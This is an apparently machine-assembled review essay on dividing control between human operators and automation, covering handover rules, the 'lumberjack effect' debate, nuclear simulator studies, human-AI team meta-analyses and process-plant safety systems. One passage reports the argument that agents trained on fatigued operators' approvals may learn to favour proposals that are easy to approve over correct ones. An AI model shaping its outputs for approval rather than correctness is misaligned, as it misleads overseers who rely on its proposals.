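The machine should therefore decide at night and the operator during the day. The timed veto does at least as well as either arrangement, and nobody has to switch between them. But this depends on her judging each alarm. Since most alarms are false, she may get into the habit of cancelling them all, and the loss would then be 40 per alarm. A formula that treats her error rate as fixed can't predict this change in her behaviour.

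### A threshold for human takeover

In August 2026, *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* proposed a rule that includes the chance that the human will actually step in. It uses four quantities:

- *D* is the extra future cost of leaving the machine in control rather than the human.
- *h* is the cost to the human of taking over, such as the effort of switching attention.
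- *a* is the cost to the machine of requesting a handover.
- *p* is the probability that the human takes over when she should but the machine hasn't asked.

Leaving the machine in control costs *D*. Relying on the human to step in unasked costs *h* + (1 − *p*)*D*, because the machine remains in control with probability 1 − *p*. A handover that the machine requests costs *h* + *a* but is certain to happen. The paper's test used *h* = 0.3 and *a* = 0.2. If *D* is 0.6, the costs for an alert and an inattentive human are as follows.

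| Option | Alert (*p* = 0.7) | Inattentive (*p* = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the machine in control | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Rely on the human to step in unasked | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Have the machine request a handover | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Stepping in unasked is worthwhile if *D* is at least *h*/*p*, and it is no worse than a requested handover if *D* is at most *a*/(1 − *p*). Both conditions can hold only if *p* is at least *h*/(*h* + *a*), which is 0.6 here. If *p* is lower, designers should not rely on the human to step in unasked, and the paper recommends alerting her or making it easier to take over.

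The published switching rule seems to contain a mistake when *p* is low. With *p* = 0.3 and *D* = 0.4, it triggers a handover with a loss of 0.5, although leaving the machine in control would give a loss of only 0.4. This apparent mistake does not affect the threshold.

The test was a simulation of a small drone descending to a set height. The rule gave a total cost of 40.5, compared with 43.2 when the "human" flew throughout and 45.6 when the machine did. A simpler rule that switched whenever the drone was too far from its target had the highest cost, 55.3, so badly timed handovers can be worse than none. The first rule's reductions of 6% and 11% are modest, and the paper's results do not support the 35% and 47% given in its conclusion.

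The "human" was a second control program that corrected errors more aggressively, and the researchers chose its values of *p* in advance. Each run lasted three seconds and included 1.8 changes of control on average. A real operator might not have noticed the first change in that time. The paper proposes estimating *p* from how often operators have intervened before, which is reasonable where they intervene every day. But in a plant where the automation needs correcting only twice a year, collecting enough cases would take decades.

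### Limits that drift along with a fault

Some systems continually adjust how much the machine may help, based on how the human is doing. *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* (Uzun and Yildiz, September 2026) shows how this can fail. If faulty automation changes an aircraft's path, it also changes the measurements that set the automation's limits, so the limits can shift to permit the fault.

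Something similar could happen at the water plant. Suppose a rule lets the controller raise the dose by up to 10% over the previous hour's average. A fault that raises the dose by 5% each hour never breaks the rule, but after a day the dose is more than three times its starting level. A limit based on a separate calculation of the right dose would catch the fault within hours.

Uzun and Yildiz applied that remedy to a simulated F-16 whose pilot tries to follow a changing pitch angle. Their earlier method kept the pilot's workload within limits calculated from the aircraft's actual path. They define workload as the square of the pilot's control input plus the square of its rate of change. The new method calculates the limits from a second simulation in which the pilot flies without help. It also restricts how far the assisted aircraft may depart from the unassisted one. Within these limits,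 a filter applies the command closest to the automation's original command. Switching the automation off always satisfies the limits, so the filter always has a permitted command.

The table shows how the pilot's tracking error changed compared with flying alone.

| Automation | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Working normally | 30% lower | 13% lower |
| Drifting steadily | 14% higher | 1% higher |
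| Frozen at one command | 8% higher | About the same |
| Steering the opposite way | 62% higher | 11% higher |
| Amplified 35 times | 77% higher | 13% lower |

The filter prevents most of the harm but also removes more than half of the benefit the automation provides when it works properly. Whether the filter is worth using depends on how often the automation fails, which the simulation can't show.

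The proof also assumes that the computer knows what the pilot is trying to do and has an accurate model of how she does it. This was true in the simulation because the simulated pilot and the filter used the same equations. No real pilot flew with the filter. The filter keeps the aircraft close to where the pilot alone would take it, which is a poor idea if she has lost consciousness, so it would work against the ground-collision avoidance system that has saved F-16 pilots.

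### Computing an authority rule from a model of the driver

Reactive synthesis combines the state machines used to find mode confusion with the search for an authority rule. It treats control as a game in which the software makes some moves and the human and the surroundings make the rest. An algorithm searches for a strategy that keeps the system safe whatever the human and the surroundings do, and that strategy becomes the controller. If the algorithm finds none, the designers have to give the software more power or describe the human in more detail.

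In November 2025, Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle tried this in *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, using a car following another along a single lane. They simulated the driver with ACT-R, a psychological model that takes in the situation, retrieves what to do from memory and acts, in cycles of 50 milliseconds. This model was too complicated for the game, so they used a learning algorithm that queried it repeatedly and built a simpler copy. The copy had 13 states and 52 transitions when the gap to the car in front was divided into four levels.

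The software could leave the driver alone, prompt her with a hint to check the gap again, or override her and brake. The algorithm found a strategy that avoids a collision until the car reaches its destination and overrides the driver only when the gap or the time to a collision becomes critically short. But in a sample of the simulation, the car's acceleration differed from the driver's choice in two of the three steps that began and ended with her supposedly in full control. This may reflect a delay between her decision and its effect, but a rule about authority should explain such discrepancies.

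The guarantee holds against every behaviour in the 13-state copy, which always responds to the same sequence of situations in the same way and does not include a driver who is texting. Hajnorouzi and colleagues planned to run the strategy against the full psychological simulation and refine the copy wherever the strategy failed, but they had not yet applied that refinement, and they tested no people. They also acknowledge that a real car can observe little of what its driver is thinking.

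In this framework, a level of automation is the set of actions available to the software, so the same method could compare levels. Hajnorouzi and colleagues built only the one design and left the comparison for later. That work could start with a version that only gives hints. If hints alone could guarantee safety under a realistic model of the driver, the driver could keep final authority over the brakes. Otherwise, the algorithm would identify the situations in which she would have to give up that authority.

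## Does more automation make takeover worse? Laboratory and control-room experiments

Formulas for handing over control usually treat the operator's chance of stepping in correctly as a fixed number, but that chance may depend on how much of the work is automated. An operator who has watched a controller set the chlorine dose for six months may take over more slowly than one who sets it by hand every morning. If so, automating more of the work also makes operators less able to override the machine's mistakes.

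Endsley and Kaber tested whether more automation makes takeover worse in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*. Thirty students ran a simulated control task in which conditions kept changing. The task involved watching displays, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. The machine did different parts in different trials, and several times it failed and left the students to recover.

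Letting the machine carry out the actions helped most while it was working, but made the students worse at recovering when it failed. This is probably because a machine acts faster and with fewer slips, while a person who acts for herself stays in practice and sees how the system responds. When the machine selected the option instead, workload was lower and situation awareness was higher, but performance improved only slightly. When student and machine generated options together, they did worse than either did alone.

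These results raise a concern about approval, where a person selects the action but the machine carries it out, because carrying out the action kept people ready to take over in this experiment. A water plant that applied this finding would let the automated controller choose the dose and have the operator set the pump. An experiment with thirty students on one task is not enough evidence to redesign a plant, but it is a reason to doubt that keeping a person "in the loop" helps equally at every stage.

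### Eighteen experiments ranked by degree of automation

The pooled analysis that Jamieson and Skraaning criticised for relying on students was published in 2014 and covered 18 such experiments. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call the pattern in its results the "lumberjack effect" in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, because taller trees fall harder. More automation improves performance and lowers workload while the automation works. When it fails, people who had more automation perform worse and are less aware of what the system is doing.

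The analysts ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation, with fully manual work at the bottom. A condition ranked higher if the machine did more at one stage of the work or also did work at a later stage. For example, a hospital system that recommends a treatment ranks above one that only points out abnormal symptoms. They then ranked the same conditions by how well people did and compared the two rankings:

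correlation = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Three conditions can be compared in three pairs. The correlation is 1 if performance rises with automation in all three pairs, and 0.33 if it falls in one. The analysts treated differences that were not statistically significant as ties, which the full formula adjusts for.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation | p |
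|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 | 0.0005 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 | 0.031 |
| Workload people reported | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |

The last column is the probability of an average at least this far in the predicted direction if automation had no effect. Testing for an effect in either direction would roughly double these values, and only the benefit in normal running would then be below the usual threshold of 0.05. In the nine experiments with a breakdown, performance was worse with more automation in five, practically unrelated to it in three and better in one.

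The 1999 experiment with 30 students is one of the three with practically no relation (+0.03), even though it found that automating execution harmed recovery. The harm came from automating one part of the work, an effect that a ranking from less to more automation can hide.

The meta-analysis also reported a boundary between machines that only analyse information and machines that help choose or carry out an action, which would be useful to designers. In six experiments whose conditions crossed that boundary, the correlation between the degree of automation and performance after a breakdown was −0.90, compared with −0.34 overall. But only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown, and both were run by researchers who also worked on the meta-analysis. The boundary is plausible, and it fits the idea that people who choose actions themselves stay better prepared, but two experiments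 can't establish it for control rooms and hospitals.

The correlations also don't measure how much worse people get. A significant delay of two seconds counts the same as a significant delay of two minutes. To tell whether an operator can still close a valve in time, a designer needs to know how long the delay is.

### What the experiments with professionals found

Jamieson and Skraaning looked separately at the four experiments that had not used students.

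| Participants | Performance while the automation worked | Performance after it broke down |
|---|---|---|
| Military personnel new to the task | Worse with more automation | Not measured |
| Active-duty military personnel on a futuristic task | No relation | Not measured |
| Air traffic controllers | No relation | No relation |
| Airline pilots | Better with more automation | Not measured |

As Jamieson and Skraaning point out, none of the four studies shows the trade-off. But three of them could not have shown that automation makes takeover worse, because they did not measure takeover. The case against the lumberjack effect among professionals therefore began with one study of 20 air traffic controllers, who used a tool that predicted conflicts between aircraft. A later critic read even that study as mild support for the effect, because the controllers seemed to do better by hand than with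 an unreliable tool, though the difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.14).

The military studies were also small, with six participants in one and three per condition in the other, so they are weak evidence for either side.

### Licensed crews at a simulated nuclear plant

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, reported a more realistic test, in which eight licensed crews of three worked in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant. Their slides, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, date the experiment to 2002, so its automation followed written procedures and did not learn.

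The crews used a computerised procedure system, which guides operators through the steps of a task. Each crew worked with a manual version and with three increasingly automated ones. Every scenario had the same three phases:

1. The crew spent about half an hour testing the system that relieves excess pressure. One valve stuck open, which stopped the automated procedure because the conditions for its next step were not met. The crew could solve the problem by closing a second valve, called a block valve.
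2. A new disturbance, such as a leak, brought the pressure relief system into use, and the valve stuck again. The crew now had to close the block valve quickly to avoid losing coolant.
3. The reactor shut down automatically, which used the faulty valve once more.

With more automation, the crews were not significantly slower or worse at handling the fault, and their workload did not change. Their measured situation awareness rose, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. But the operators reported more difficulty working with the automation and more trouble staying in the loop.

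Jamieson and Skraaning's slides describe two other simulator studies with similar results. In one, run by the French electricity company EDF, automated procedures made normal work more efficient without affecting awareness or the handling of failures. However, most participants were engineers, and they worked alone and could ignore the procedure system. In the other, automation took a plant from a cold start to half power, and the operators helped when something failed. The researchers searched the records for operators who had lost track of events and found 17 probable cases. After experts examined these cases, the researchers concluded that the expected loss of performance had not occurred.

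### Whether the nuclear test was fair

Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment with eight crews could not refute the lumberjack effect. The experiment did not measure performance in normal running, so it could not test a trade-off between normal running and failure. They also doubted that eight crews were enough to detect a difference. If more automation slowed crews by half a standard deviation of the differences between conditions, a simple comparison of two conditions with eight crews would find a significant effect only about 23% of the time.

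Jamieson and Skraaning replied in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) that the evidence does not support applying the lumberjack effect to complex work. They added data from two more scenarios, which raised the estimated chance of detecting an effect to 94%, and again found none on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). A large effect on those crews is therefore unlikely, but the 94% depends on the size of effect they were looking for, so they could still have missed a small one.

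The finding on situation awareness is weaker. After each scenario, the operators rated how important plant measurements had been, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of experts. Wickens and colleagues object that an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Jamieson and Skraaning chose the questionnaire partly because pausing a simulator to ask questions disturbs the crew, which is reasonable, but the objection still holds. The result shows that the crews with more automation better understood what had mattered, though they may have worked it out only by the end.

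Wickens and colleagues also think that Jamieson and Skraaning gave too little weight to the operators' complaints. Experienced crews may sense that they are close to losing track before their performance suffers, or they may just dislike an unfamiliar system. The complaints are a good reason to run a harder test, but they don't show that the crews took over badly.

Repetition is another problem, because every crew met a stuck valve in all four scenarios, and only the first can have been a real surprise. The experimenters answer that the task stayed difficult, since some crews never found the block-valve solution and others were slow to apply it again. This shows that not every crew had learned the answer, but it doesn't make the later failures surprising. Surprise matters here because other research suggests that people are worst at detecting the first failure of a reliable machine.

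The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Wickens and colleagues conclude that it is still unclear whether the effect applies in real workplaces, and Jamieson and Skraaning warn designers not to assume it does.

### What counts as a failure of automation

The remaining objection is that the nuclear experiment tested a different kind of failure. Wickens and colleagues argue that the lumberjack effect is about failures of the supporting machine, such as a procedure system recommending a wrong step. In the nuclear experiment, a valve failed while the procedure system worked as designed. More help from a working system might well make a fault in the plant easier to handle.

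Skraaning and Jamieson responded with a broader definition in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2023), which drew 15 commentaries in 2024. They sort failures involving automation into three kinds, and the water plant has an example of each.

| Kind of failure | What goes wrong | At the water plant |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary | One part or function of the automation breaks | The dosing controller loses power |
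| Systemic | Connected parts produce a wrong action together, often because of false data | Mud fouls the analyser, and the controller correctly computes a dose from a wrong reading |
| Breakdown between human and machine | The design doesn't fit what people can see or understand | The controller changes mode and the operator has no way to tell |

They list human and organisational mistakes, such as poor training, separately. False sensor data contributed to the 737 MAX crashes and the Qantas dives, so a definition that covered only broken automation would leave out some of the best-known cases. One critic who otherwise sided with Wickens and colleagues agreed that the stuck valve was a fair example of how automation fails in practice.

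The distinction matters for takeover because some failures are harder to notice than others. An operator soon knows she has to act when a controller loses power and stops, but she may need much longer to notice a fouled analyser, because the controller keeps running and displays a normal reading. In the meta-analysis, takeover meant resuming a task after a complete breakdown, which is the easier case. Driving research has the same gap. A review that classified 93 failures staged in experiments found only two studies that used systemic failures.

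In *Framing Automation and Human Error*, Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024) prefer to classify failures by how they arise. One class is automation that works as built in a situation its designers did not foresee. For example, when a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX, the cockpit door opened automatically, as intended after a loss of cabin pressure, and then blocked a toilet door. They add that operators regard any loss of support as a failure of the automation, whichever component caused it.

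A classification can also influence who gets the blame. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, worries that the term "automation failure" directs investigators to the technology and "human performance challenges" directs them to the operator, while the organisation that never tested the combination escapes attention. In her hospital example, patient monitors each work correctly but together sound so many alarms that staff stop responding. She suggests giving one problem several labels, so that everyone responsible for part of it has to help fix it. Mumaw thinks human factors specialists should spend less effort classifying failures and more on the interface.

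Critics of the classification also point out that nobody has shown that people respond differently to each kind of failure. Cooke's *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems* describes an experiment which suggests that people's responses depend on what they think has failed. Teams of three used a simulated remotely piloted aircraft to photograph targets. One member was a researcher's accomplice who played an intelligent machine and sometimes misunderstood the others. At other times, part of a display failed.

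When the display failed, the two real participants worked around it by telling each other the missing information. When the supposed AI failed, they could only keep repeating their request, and many teams moved on without the photograph. Some participants assumed they were at fault because they thought the AI should know the task better than they did. A person who thinks this way is unlikely to use an override, even with plenty of time.

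### What a plant or hospital designer can infer

Newer research has not settled the dispute. In *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure*, Schreck, Matthews and colleagues (2025) again studied automated procedures in a simulated nuclear plant, this time with a second task competing for attention. This helps address critics who had blamed the earlier null result partly on a lack of competing work. But the study is about workload and trust, which are only part of the trade-off.

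The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ran three large experiments in which novices did common control-room tasks, then tested formerly licensed operators in a full-scope simulator to check whether the findings applied to professionals. Researchers could test the lumberjack effect in the same way, by staging the same automation failures for both groups.

Until someone does, a designer can reasonably expect automation to improve normal running, though even that finding comes mostly from students. She should treat worse takeover as a real possibility, especially if the machine chooses and carries out actions, but has no basis for putting a number on it. Without a number, she can't complete even a simple comparison. More automation is worthwhile if:

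routine gain per year > failures per year × extra loss per failure

Suppose a higher degree of automation saves a hospital 30 units of loss a year when it works, but fails twice a year. It is worthwhile only if each failure causes, on average, less than 15 units more loss than it would with less automation. A correlation of −0.34 doesn't show whether the extra loss is 1 unit or 100.

The question hardly matters in some systems. Van Paassen and colleagues give the example of the computers that control aircraft engines, which are so reliable that pilots could not make flying safer by controlling the engines directly. They think full automation suits closed systems, such as a lift in its shaft, whose contact with the outside world designers can define and measure. Street traffic is an open system. By that reasoning, an infusion pump can safely regulate its own motor, but the right dose depends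 on a patient who may change in ways the pump cannot measure, so a nurse's ability to take over remains important.

For an open system, the designer's best evidence will come from a test with her own staff. The test should include a false sensor reading as well as a machine that stops, and measure how long the operator takes to gain control. Each operator can provide only one good measurement, because only the first failure is a surprise. If 20 nurses all take over in time, the true rate of late takeovers could still be as high as 14%. At a water plant with eight operators, the rate could be as high as 31% even if all eight were on time, so the plant also needs a protection that works when nobody takes over, such as a valve that closes by itself.

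## Experiments with people supervising learned systems

Most of the automation in the takeover experiments followed written rules, so an engineer could list everything it might do. An autopilot, for example, has a finite list of named modes, which pilots can learn and a model checker can search for traps.

A learned controller has no such list. Suppose the water plant replaces its dosing rules with a neural network, a large formula whose numbers a computer has adjusted to fit past data. The network takes in the flow, temperature, muddiness and chlorine reading and returns a dose. A small change in the readings usually changes the dose a little, but it may change the dose a lot where the network had few examples to learn from, and nothing marks where those readings begin. The simulated formaldehyde plant in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) used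 a similar system to advise operators. One model predicted a failure before the alarm sounded, and another, which had learned by trial and error, gave the operator the exact value to enter.

Like the neural network, an autopilot computes continuous commands, but the pilot can know what it is set to hold in each mode. The network has no modes for an operator to confuse, but the dose can still surprise her. Retraining can change its response to any combination of readings, and the engineers may not know which responses have changed.

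### Substitutes for a mode display

Pilots can use a mode label to see what the machine is set to do and how it will respond to their next command. Designers of a learned controller could instead state the conditions in which it is safe to use, show its confidence level, or show its next action.

Exams like those for air traffic controllers are one way to state the limits within which an AI agent should be used. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) assess AI agents on the simulator course that trainee controllers take, with expert instructors helping to judge the results. A supervisor could learn from a pass what kinds of traffic an agent can handle, much as they would from a colleague's licence. But an exam covers only a sample of situations. A person who passes will probably cope with similar ones, but this is less safe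 to assume of a neural network.

In *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues propose a power-grid agent that sounds an alarm in advance when it has low confidence in its own actions. The alarm would give the operator more of the time she needs for a real override. It would not help if the agent were confident but wrong, as it might be if there were mud on a sensor.

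Their work belongs to AI4REALNET, a European project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic. A presentation by AI4REALNET (2026) describes a grid assistant with an alarm function and agents trained by trial and error. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, a progress report to September 2025, lists 62 measures and 12 scenarios for evaluating such systems, along with protocols for testing operators' workload and trust. It gives no results from operators.

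The best evidence on confidence displays comes from other kinds of work and is discouraging. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that neither showing the AI's confidence nor explaining its answer significantly changed how well people and AI performed together. That average covers many kinds of display, so an alarm that gives an operator extra minutes might do better than a percentage beside an answer.

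Another approach is for the system to present several options. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe GridOptions as the first AI-based decision-support tool in the control room of a transmission grid operator. It shows evidence for and against each option, so the human operator has to choose one instead of accepting or rejecting a single recommendation. This is about level 3 on the ten-level scale.

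### Showing air traffic controllers the plan

In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) tested displays of planned actions. Air traffic controllers watched two agents, Hawk and Falcon, manage simulated traffic and commented aloud. Hawk follows rules and chooses one instruction at a time. Falcon plans routes for many aircraft together and draws them on the screen. Both displays highlighted the other aircraft that had influenced each decision.

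The highlighting helped the controllers diagnose mistakes. For example, Hawk treated a faster aircraft as a threat to the one ahead, but the controllers saw that it was gaining at only 12 knots and judged Hawk too cautious. They valued Falcon's complete plans but found them harder to interpret. When an agent repeated a mistake, the controllers trusted it less, even if its behaviour was safe.

This result partly agrees with the cockpit research. A plainer display and a lesson helped MD-11 pilots, but 747 pilots sometimes looked at a mode label without understanding it. Air traffic controllers found a plan useful only if they could understand it in time. However, the test reported here was preliminary, and neither agent was a learned system.

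*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes a display that lets controllers replay an agent's decisions step by step. The display is meant for training and later review, because so much detail would burden controllers during routine work.

### When an explanation gives people a reason to refuse

Learned advice featured in an experiment with 34 professional air traffic controllers in Italy and Sweden, which Westin, Borst and colleagues, in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, report. Each controller first resolved 36 simulated conflicts by hand. Weeks later, an automated agent managed similar traffic and proposed a turn whenever two aircraft were on course to meet. Its advice came from one of three sources:

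- a "personal" model of the controller's own habits, which the researchers constructed by hand because they had too little data to train one
- a neural network trained on the whole group's solutions
- a program that had learned by trial and error and ignored the controllers' preferences

The simplest display showed only the proposed turn. A second added a diagram of safe and unsafe headings, and a third also stated in words the software's target distance between the aircraft.

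The researchers expected controllers to respond better to advice that came with more information, but they found no significant overall effect, and the trend was in the opposite direction. In one Italian scenario, the trial-and-error program aimed to keep the aircraft 7.7 nautical miles apart. With the fullest explanation, controllers who usually chose a similar distance typically kept that distance, while the others changed it by a median of 2.57 miles. The usual minimum is 5 miles, so the disagreement was mostly about how much margin to add.

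An explanation can therefore give a person with final authority a useful reason to refuse. But Westin and colleagues measured how controllers responded to advice, not whether they caught dangerous advice, so the experiment can't show that explanations led to better overrides. It also doesn't contradict the MD-11 result, because a person who understands a proposal better may like it less.

The controllers' authority also differed between the two countries. In Italy, they could change the proposed turn or replace it with a climb or descent, but they had to move the aircraft the software chose. In Sweden, they could reject the proposal and move the other aircraft. Acceptance rates are weaker evidence of agreement when controllers can't refuse the part of a proposal they disagree with.

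These were simulations, and *Solution space path planning* (2026) describes machine learning as a long way from use in operational air traffic control. Most of the evidence on whether people improve an AI's decisions therefore comes from outside control rooms.

### Do people with AI beat the better of the two alone?

The 2024 meta-analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour* covered experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people performed alone, how well the AI performed alone and how well the two performed together. Vaccaro and colleagues expressed the results as 370 effect sizes. An effect size is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores.

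| Comparison | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| People with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination beat both when people alone were better than the AI. In one experiment, the AI was 73% accurate at each of two tasks. People spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. They classified birds correctly 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are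 good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine.

A newer analysis of 420 papers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) in *AutoAnalysis*, finds the same pattern for generative AI. Almost none of the papers were in the earlier analysis. People with AI did better than people alone (+0.53). In the 171 comparisons that included the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (−0.35). AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so individual figures may be wrong.

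The two analyses differ on the effect of explanations. In the newer one, working with AI improved people's performance over working alone by more when the AI's answers came with explanations. This may only be because explanations lead people to accept more of the AI's answers, which helps when the AI is better at the task than they are. Combinations of people and AI also did better when each handled different parts of the work. Both results are associations, and other differences between the experiments could explain them.

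### What the last word is worth

In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. If the person never intervened, the result would be as good as the AI alone. The change in accuracy from giving her the last word is:

P(AI is wrong) × P(she corrects it) − P(AI is right) × P(she replaces it with a wrong answer)

For the hotel reviews, this comes to −4 percentage points, because people introduced more errors than they corrected. For the birds, it comes to +17 points.

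As the AI improves, the person has to be more careful about when she overrules it. Suppose she corrects half of its errors. If the AI is right 73% of the time, she can wrongly overrule up to 18% of its correct answers before the two together do worse than the AI alone. If it is right 98% of the time, she can wrongly overrule only about 1%. A person who once improved the results can therefore start to make them worse, even though her own skill hasn't changed.

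This isn't enough to take final authority away from a water operator, because the formula counts all errors equally. If an uncorrected overdose does 20 times as much harm as a needless refusal, she can wrongly refuse about 20% of good doses before she does more harm than good. The experiments also compared a person with final authority to an AI working alone, and rarely tested having the person advise and the AI decide.

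Most of the tasks were also unlike controlling a physical process. About 85% of the effect sizes came from tasks in which people chose among fixed options. Such tasks are convenient because researchers can give an online volunteer many separate cases with known answers. Someone identifying a bird in a photograph can think without the situation changing, and needs no practice to take over from the software. An experiment on running a chemical plant needs a simulator and trained operators, and each command changes the situation for the next one.

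The pattern agrees with some of the cockpit evidence. The F-16's ground-collision system takes over only when the machine is clearly better than the pilot. On the 737 MAX, the pilots were better than MCAS, but the design forced them to counteract it. The laboratory experiments can't reveal this kind of problem because the person's final answer always took effect.

One experiment suggests that people may work less well with a teammate simply because they think it is a machine. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), all-human teams did better than teams with an "AI" member that a human expert was secretly operating, though the difference was not significant on easy tasks. Belief may not explain the whole gap, because an expert posing as a machine may not act or communicate as freely as a normal teammate.

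### A better machine that makes new mistakes

To decide when to overrule an AI, a person has to learn where it goes wrong, but an update can make that knowledge obsolete. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, tested this with online workers who judged whether each of 150 objects was defective, with an AI's help. A worker could accept the AI's answer, gaining 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or use a check that was always right but earned nothing. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its errors followed a pattern, such as failing on all blue squares.

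Halfway through, an update raised the AI's accuracy to 85%. Teams did better when the update only removed errors, but when it also introduced errors on objects the AI used to get right, they did worse than teams whose AI had not improved.

Under these payments, a worker who knows exactly where the old AI fails can check those objects and accept the other 80%, earning an average of 3.2 cents per object. In the extreme case where all of the new AI's errors fall on objects the worker has learned to accept, 65% of the objects earn 4 cents each and 15% lose 16 cents each, so the average falls to 0.2 cents until the worker notices.

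Bansal and colleagues measure this risk with a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right

Researchers trained prediction programs on 200 examples and then on 5,000, using data on hospital deaths, loans and reoffending. The larger training set always improved overall performance, but compatibility ranged from only 0.40 to 0.76. Penalizing new errors during training raised compatibility, at first with little loss of accuracy. An ordinary update adds a smaller proportion of new data, so these scores may exaggerate the disruption that updates usually cause.

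Later work adapted the penalty to individual users. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) reports that choosing the best method for each user improved the trade-off between accuracy and compatibility by 12.7% on average in one test. The gain ranged from about 4% to 60%, so it isn't clear that every operator would benefit.

The 737 MAX case is consistent with the 2019 finding, because pilots of earlier 737s would have expected pulling back on the column to stop MCAS, and it did not. Boeing could have described this change in a sentence, but engineers who retrain a network have to find out what changed before they can describe it. The water plant could run the old and new versions on last year's readings and show operators every hour in which the doses differ by more than 10%. A second exam would be less informative, because both versions could get the same score while making different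 mistakes.

### Approving one action after another

Approval also depends on people continuing to pay attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising AI agents wears down the skills that supervision requires. An agent that repeatedly asks for permission can cause "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. The paper reviews other research and includes no new experiment. Much of its evidence on AI agents concerns writing software, where experienced programmers have treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do.

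Experience in airline cockpits supports the argument, since crews who called out every mode change still became confused. Clicking "approve" is probably no better evidence of understanding than calling out a mode change.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a danger that ordinary autopilots don't pose. Developers may use operators' approvals to train the next version of an agent. If tired operators approve nearly everything, training can favour proposals that are easy to approve over those that are correct. The water plant could guard against this by training its dosing controller on later laboratory tests of the water rather than on operators' approvals.

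They suggest having people record their own decision before they see the AI's, practise regularly without it, and review some proposals that contain deliberate errors. These errors would show how often an operator corrects the machine, which is one of the unknown terms in the formula for the last word. At a water plant, the software would have to stop a deliberately wrong dose from reaching the pump if the operator approved it. Operators may resent such tests, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that managers could use the results for surveillance.

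If a system asked for approval less often, its operators would be less fatigued, but this can bring back mode confusion. van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2026), in *Designing by Degree*, propose two settings for a fleet of uncrewed naval boats. In one, the system asks before it takes critical actions. In the other, it carries out routine manoeuvres and lets the operator override them afterwards. Four naval experts evaluated the designs, and their preferences depended on the situation and the stage of the decision. The designers acknowledge that people may misunderstand who is in control when the settings can change.

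The names of the settings could add to the confusion. The "human-approved" setting lets the system act without approval once a visible countdown expires, so it is a timed veto. Van Tuijn and colleagues suggest locking critical tasks into this setting before a mission. That would prevent an unexpected switch, but an operator who takes the name literally might still think the system will wait for her answer.

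## Factories and process plants: evidence from systems in operation

Refineries and chemical plants divided authority between people and machines long before anyone proposed using controllers trained by machine learning. A typical plant has three layers of control. In routine operation, a computer compares each measurement with a target and adjusts a valve or pump without human approval. If a measurement drifts too far, an alarm alerts the operator, who decides what to do. If it reaches a dangerous value, a separate safety system shuts the equipment down, even if the operator wants to keep it running.

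The safety system normally has its own sensors, computer and valves, so that a fault in routine control cannot disable it. IEC 61511, the international standard for such systems in process plants, ranks them by how often they fail when needed. A system at the second of the four levels fails less than once in every 100 times it is needed.

An operator can usually stop the process at any time by pressing a button, but keeping the safety system from shutting it down is much harder. To bypass a safety sensor, even for a repair, she normally needs a key or password, written permission and another way to watch for the danger. The process therefore runs only while the operator and the safety system both allow it. Pilots and flight computers can't share authority this way because an aircraft can't stop in midair.

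In 2008, operators restarting a unit at a Bayer CropScience pesticide plant in West Virginia bypassed a safeguard that would have kept them from feeding chemicals into a vessel before it was hot enough. The vessel exploded, and two workers died. US investigators found that operators had become used to bypassing the safeguard because the heater struggled to reach the required temperature. They had a legitimate complaint against the absent engineer, but because they had the password, they could bypass the safeguard without anyone else's agreement.

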